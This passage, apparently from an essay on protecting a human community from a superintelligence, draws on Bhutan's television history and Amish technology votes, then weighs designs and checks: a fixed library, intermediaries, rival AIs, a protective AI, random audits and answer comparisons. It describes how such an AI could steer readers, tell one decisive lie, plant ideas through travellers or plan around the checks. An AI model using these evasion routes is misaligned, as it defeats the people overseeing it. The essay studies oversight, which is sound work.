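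The government's channel began with one hour of programs a day. Rapten reports in *Mass Media* that some cable companies soon offered more than 40 foreign channels, which would amount to 960 hours a day if they all ran around the clock. Of the Thimphu residents Rapten questioned, half said they went to bed later, 35 percent said they spent less time with their neighbors, and about 30 percent said advertisements had influenced them. In one village without television, a businessman brought a video to show during a religious ceremony. The older people wanted a Bhutanese film and the younger ones an Indian or American one, and the older people ended the dispute by cutting off the electricity.

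Later evidence is more favorable. *From Mani Stones to Twitter* (Avieson, 2015) cites a 2003 study in which 66.5 percent of participants thought television's overall effect had been positive. A 2008 study found that people preferred Bhutanese programs and consumed less foreign media as more local content became available. Bhutan also remained self-governing after opening up. The king handed power to an elected government, which voters replaced in 2013.

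These studies can't show what Bhutan would have been like without television, and they asked people what they thought of television after it had changed their habits. The recovery of local programs is encouraging, but it depended on Bhutanese producers making something that foreigners didn't, and a superintelligence could probably make better Bhutanese dramas than anyone in Bhutan.

### How the Amish decide

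The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for traveling by horse and buggy, don't reject technology as a whole. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that each church district, usually sixteen to twenty households, reviews its rules twice a year. Every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. Bishops can't decide for the district, but they can delay a decision or ignore a change that is gradually spreading.

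Districts can also reverse a choice. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, Amish households installed telephones in the early 1900s and gave them up together in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused a series of quarrels. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, which kept the telephone available but inconvenient.

The media scholar Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a modern version. About 100 construction crews left one settlement every day and needed to make calls, but ministers worried about private messages and pornography. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a desk telephone that connects to the cellular network and takes its power from a car. A crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it can't send texts or reach the internet. Still, Ems often met people who owned cell phones although their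 church forbade them.

The Amish have done well as measured by population growth. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 of them, that their numbers double about every 20 years, and that at least 85 percent of their children join the church. But this growth depends on large families, which average five or more children. If couples had two children and 85 percent of them joined, the population would shrink by 15 percent each generation, to less than half after five generations. Ems also mentions drawbacks of Amish life, such as limited medicine, little formal education, strict gender roles and the shunning of people whom the church expels.

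The domain could copy the regular reviews and the shared, slightly awkward equipment, but the conditions that make them work would be harder to copy. The Amish can watch what a device does to their neighbors before they decide. Telephone companies also did not study each district's objections and design a product to overcome them, which a superintelligence could do.

Private use is another problem. In 2014 an Amish businessman warned young people in Lancaster about phones with internet access. As Nolt explains the objection, such phones make each person's choices private and invisible, so the community can no longer consider them together. A community whose residents could question a superintelligence from their bedrooms would have the same problem. Some Amish already use AI, though not many. Amish America reports one expert's estimates that fewer than half of the roughly 40,000 Amish around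 Holmes County, Ohio, have internet access and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI, which would be under 2,000 people.

### Four mixed designs

A fixed public library would be a compromise between a blackout and open exchange. The superintelligence would write it once, hand it over and never change it, so every reader would find the same text. This resembles the stable rules in *Free to Optimize*. The library would prevent the superintelligence from tailoring its words to each reader, leading someone from one question to the next, or publishing something just before a referendum. But the superintelligence would still choose what to include, and it might foresee how the whole population would react.

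The library's size matters. A comment on *Free to Optimize*, apparently by Yudkowsky, suggests that a country's laws should be short enough for one person to read in a month. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, that is 3.6 million words in 30 days, or about 36 long books. Residents could examine a library of that size thoroughly, but it would leave out almost everything the superintelligence knows. With a million books, readers would depend on the catalog, and whoever wrote it could steer them. Parliament could reduce both problems by choosing the subjects itself, but the library would still contain nothing about a disease that appeared later.

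Human-level intermediaries, either people or weaker AIs, could keep contact up to date by talking to the superintelligence and passing on its answers in their own words. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* suggests giving this job to a few people who have no other power they could misuse. Rephrasing removes clever wording but leaves the advice itself unchanged. The superintelligence could also steer the intermediaries, and they could distort messages for reasons of their own. Interpreters in Nagasaki had to record the letters that the Dutch sent on Siamese ships, and their versions sometimes differed from what the Dutch chief had dictated.

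Several AIs with opposed interests could expose one another's omissions, much as the ships from Siam exposed the Dutch. But having several adds a risk, even if their interests really are opposed. *Humble Superintelligence* points out that when an act takes only one party, a lone dissenter can carry it out even if 99 percent of the others think it is a mistake. Suppose ten superintelligences border the domain, and each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of deciding to break the silence for the residents' own good. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent per year. They could agree that nothing crosses unless all ten approve, but then a single objection could keep out the cure.

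The fourth design is a protective AI that answers to the residents and inspects whatever arrives. It could block forged videos, remove advertisements aimed at particular people and warn readers when an answer leaves something out. If it were much weaker than the superintelligence, it would miss the subtlest steering. If it were equally capable, the residents would have a second superintelligence to worry about, inside the border. It would also have to decide what counts as manipulation, which philosophers haven't settled.

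A weak protective AI with a narrow job seems safer than a strong one with a broad job. For example, the weak one could check whether two residents who asked the same question got the same answer, which takes patience and good records but not much intelligence.

### Checking on a party nobody can outthink

The residents can't tell just by reading a message carefully whether it steers them. They can check some simpler things, and how much they learn from those checks depends on what the superintelligence has promised.

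It is easiest to check that something has stayed the same. If every town keeps a printed copy of the fixed library, anyone can compare two copies. If the superintelligence has promised to give everyone the same answer, people in different towns can ask it the same question and compare the answers. Neither check shows that the library or the answers were fair to begin with.

Residents can also test claims at random. Suppose they roll dice after the answers arrive and investigate 5 percent of them, using human engineers and doctors. If the superintelligence lies 60 times, and an investigation always exposes a lie, the chance that they catch at least one is

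1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Random tests would probably expose a superintelligence that lies habitually, but they have only a 5 percent chance of catching one that tells a single lie, even if that lie decides a referendum. They also miss answers that are true but slanted.

Parliament could also measure the effects of contact by choosing at random which districts have it and comparing how people vote. To estimate a difference in opinion to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need to interview about 19,000 people in each group. That is possible with 600,000 voters, although people would talk to friends in other districts, which would make the comparison less reliable. The result would show how much contact changed opinion, but not whether the superintelligence meant to change it. It would also come too late if the vote were the referendum on self-government.

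Any message at all breaches a blackout, but the residents can check for breaches only if they can recognize the messages. A superintelligence could cheat by giving an idea to a traveler, who might repeat it for years as her own.

It would be more realistic for the residents to ask for promises about conduct that ordinary people can observe than to examine the superintelligence and find out what it is trying to do. Examining it would be the most direct test, but they would need tools for understanding a mind far more complex than their own, and might have to get those tools from the superintelligence. Promises about observable conduct might rule out some harmless contact, but they would be easier to check. For example, a promise to give everyone the same answer is much easier to check than a promise not to choose answers for their effect.

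None of these checks would reliably catch a superintelligence determined to deceive, since it would know about them and plan around them. They are more useful with one that is sincere but careless, or that wants the residents to trust it. The Dutch became more diligent after 1683 because they wanted to keep trading in Nagasaki, but a superintelligence may not want anything in the domain as much.
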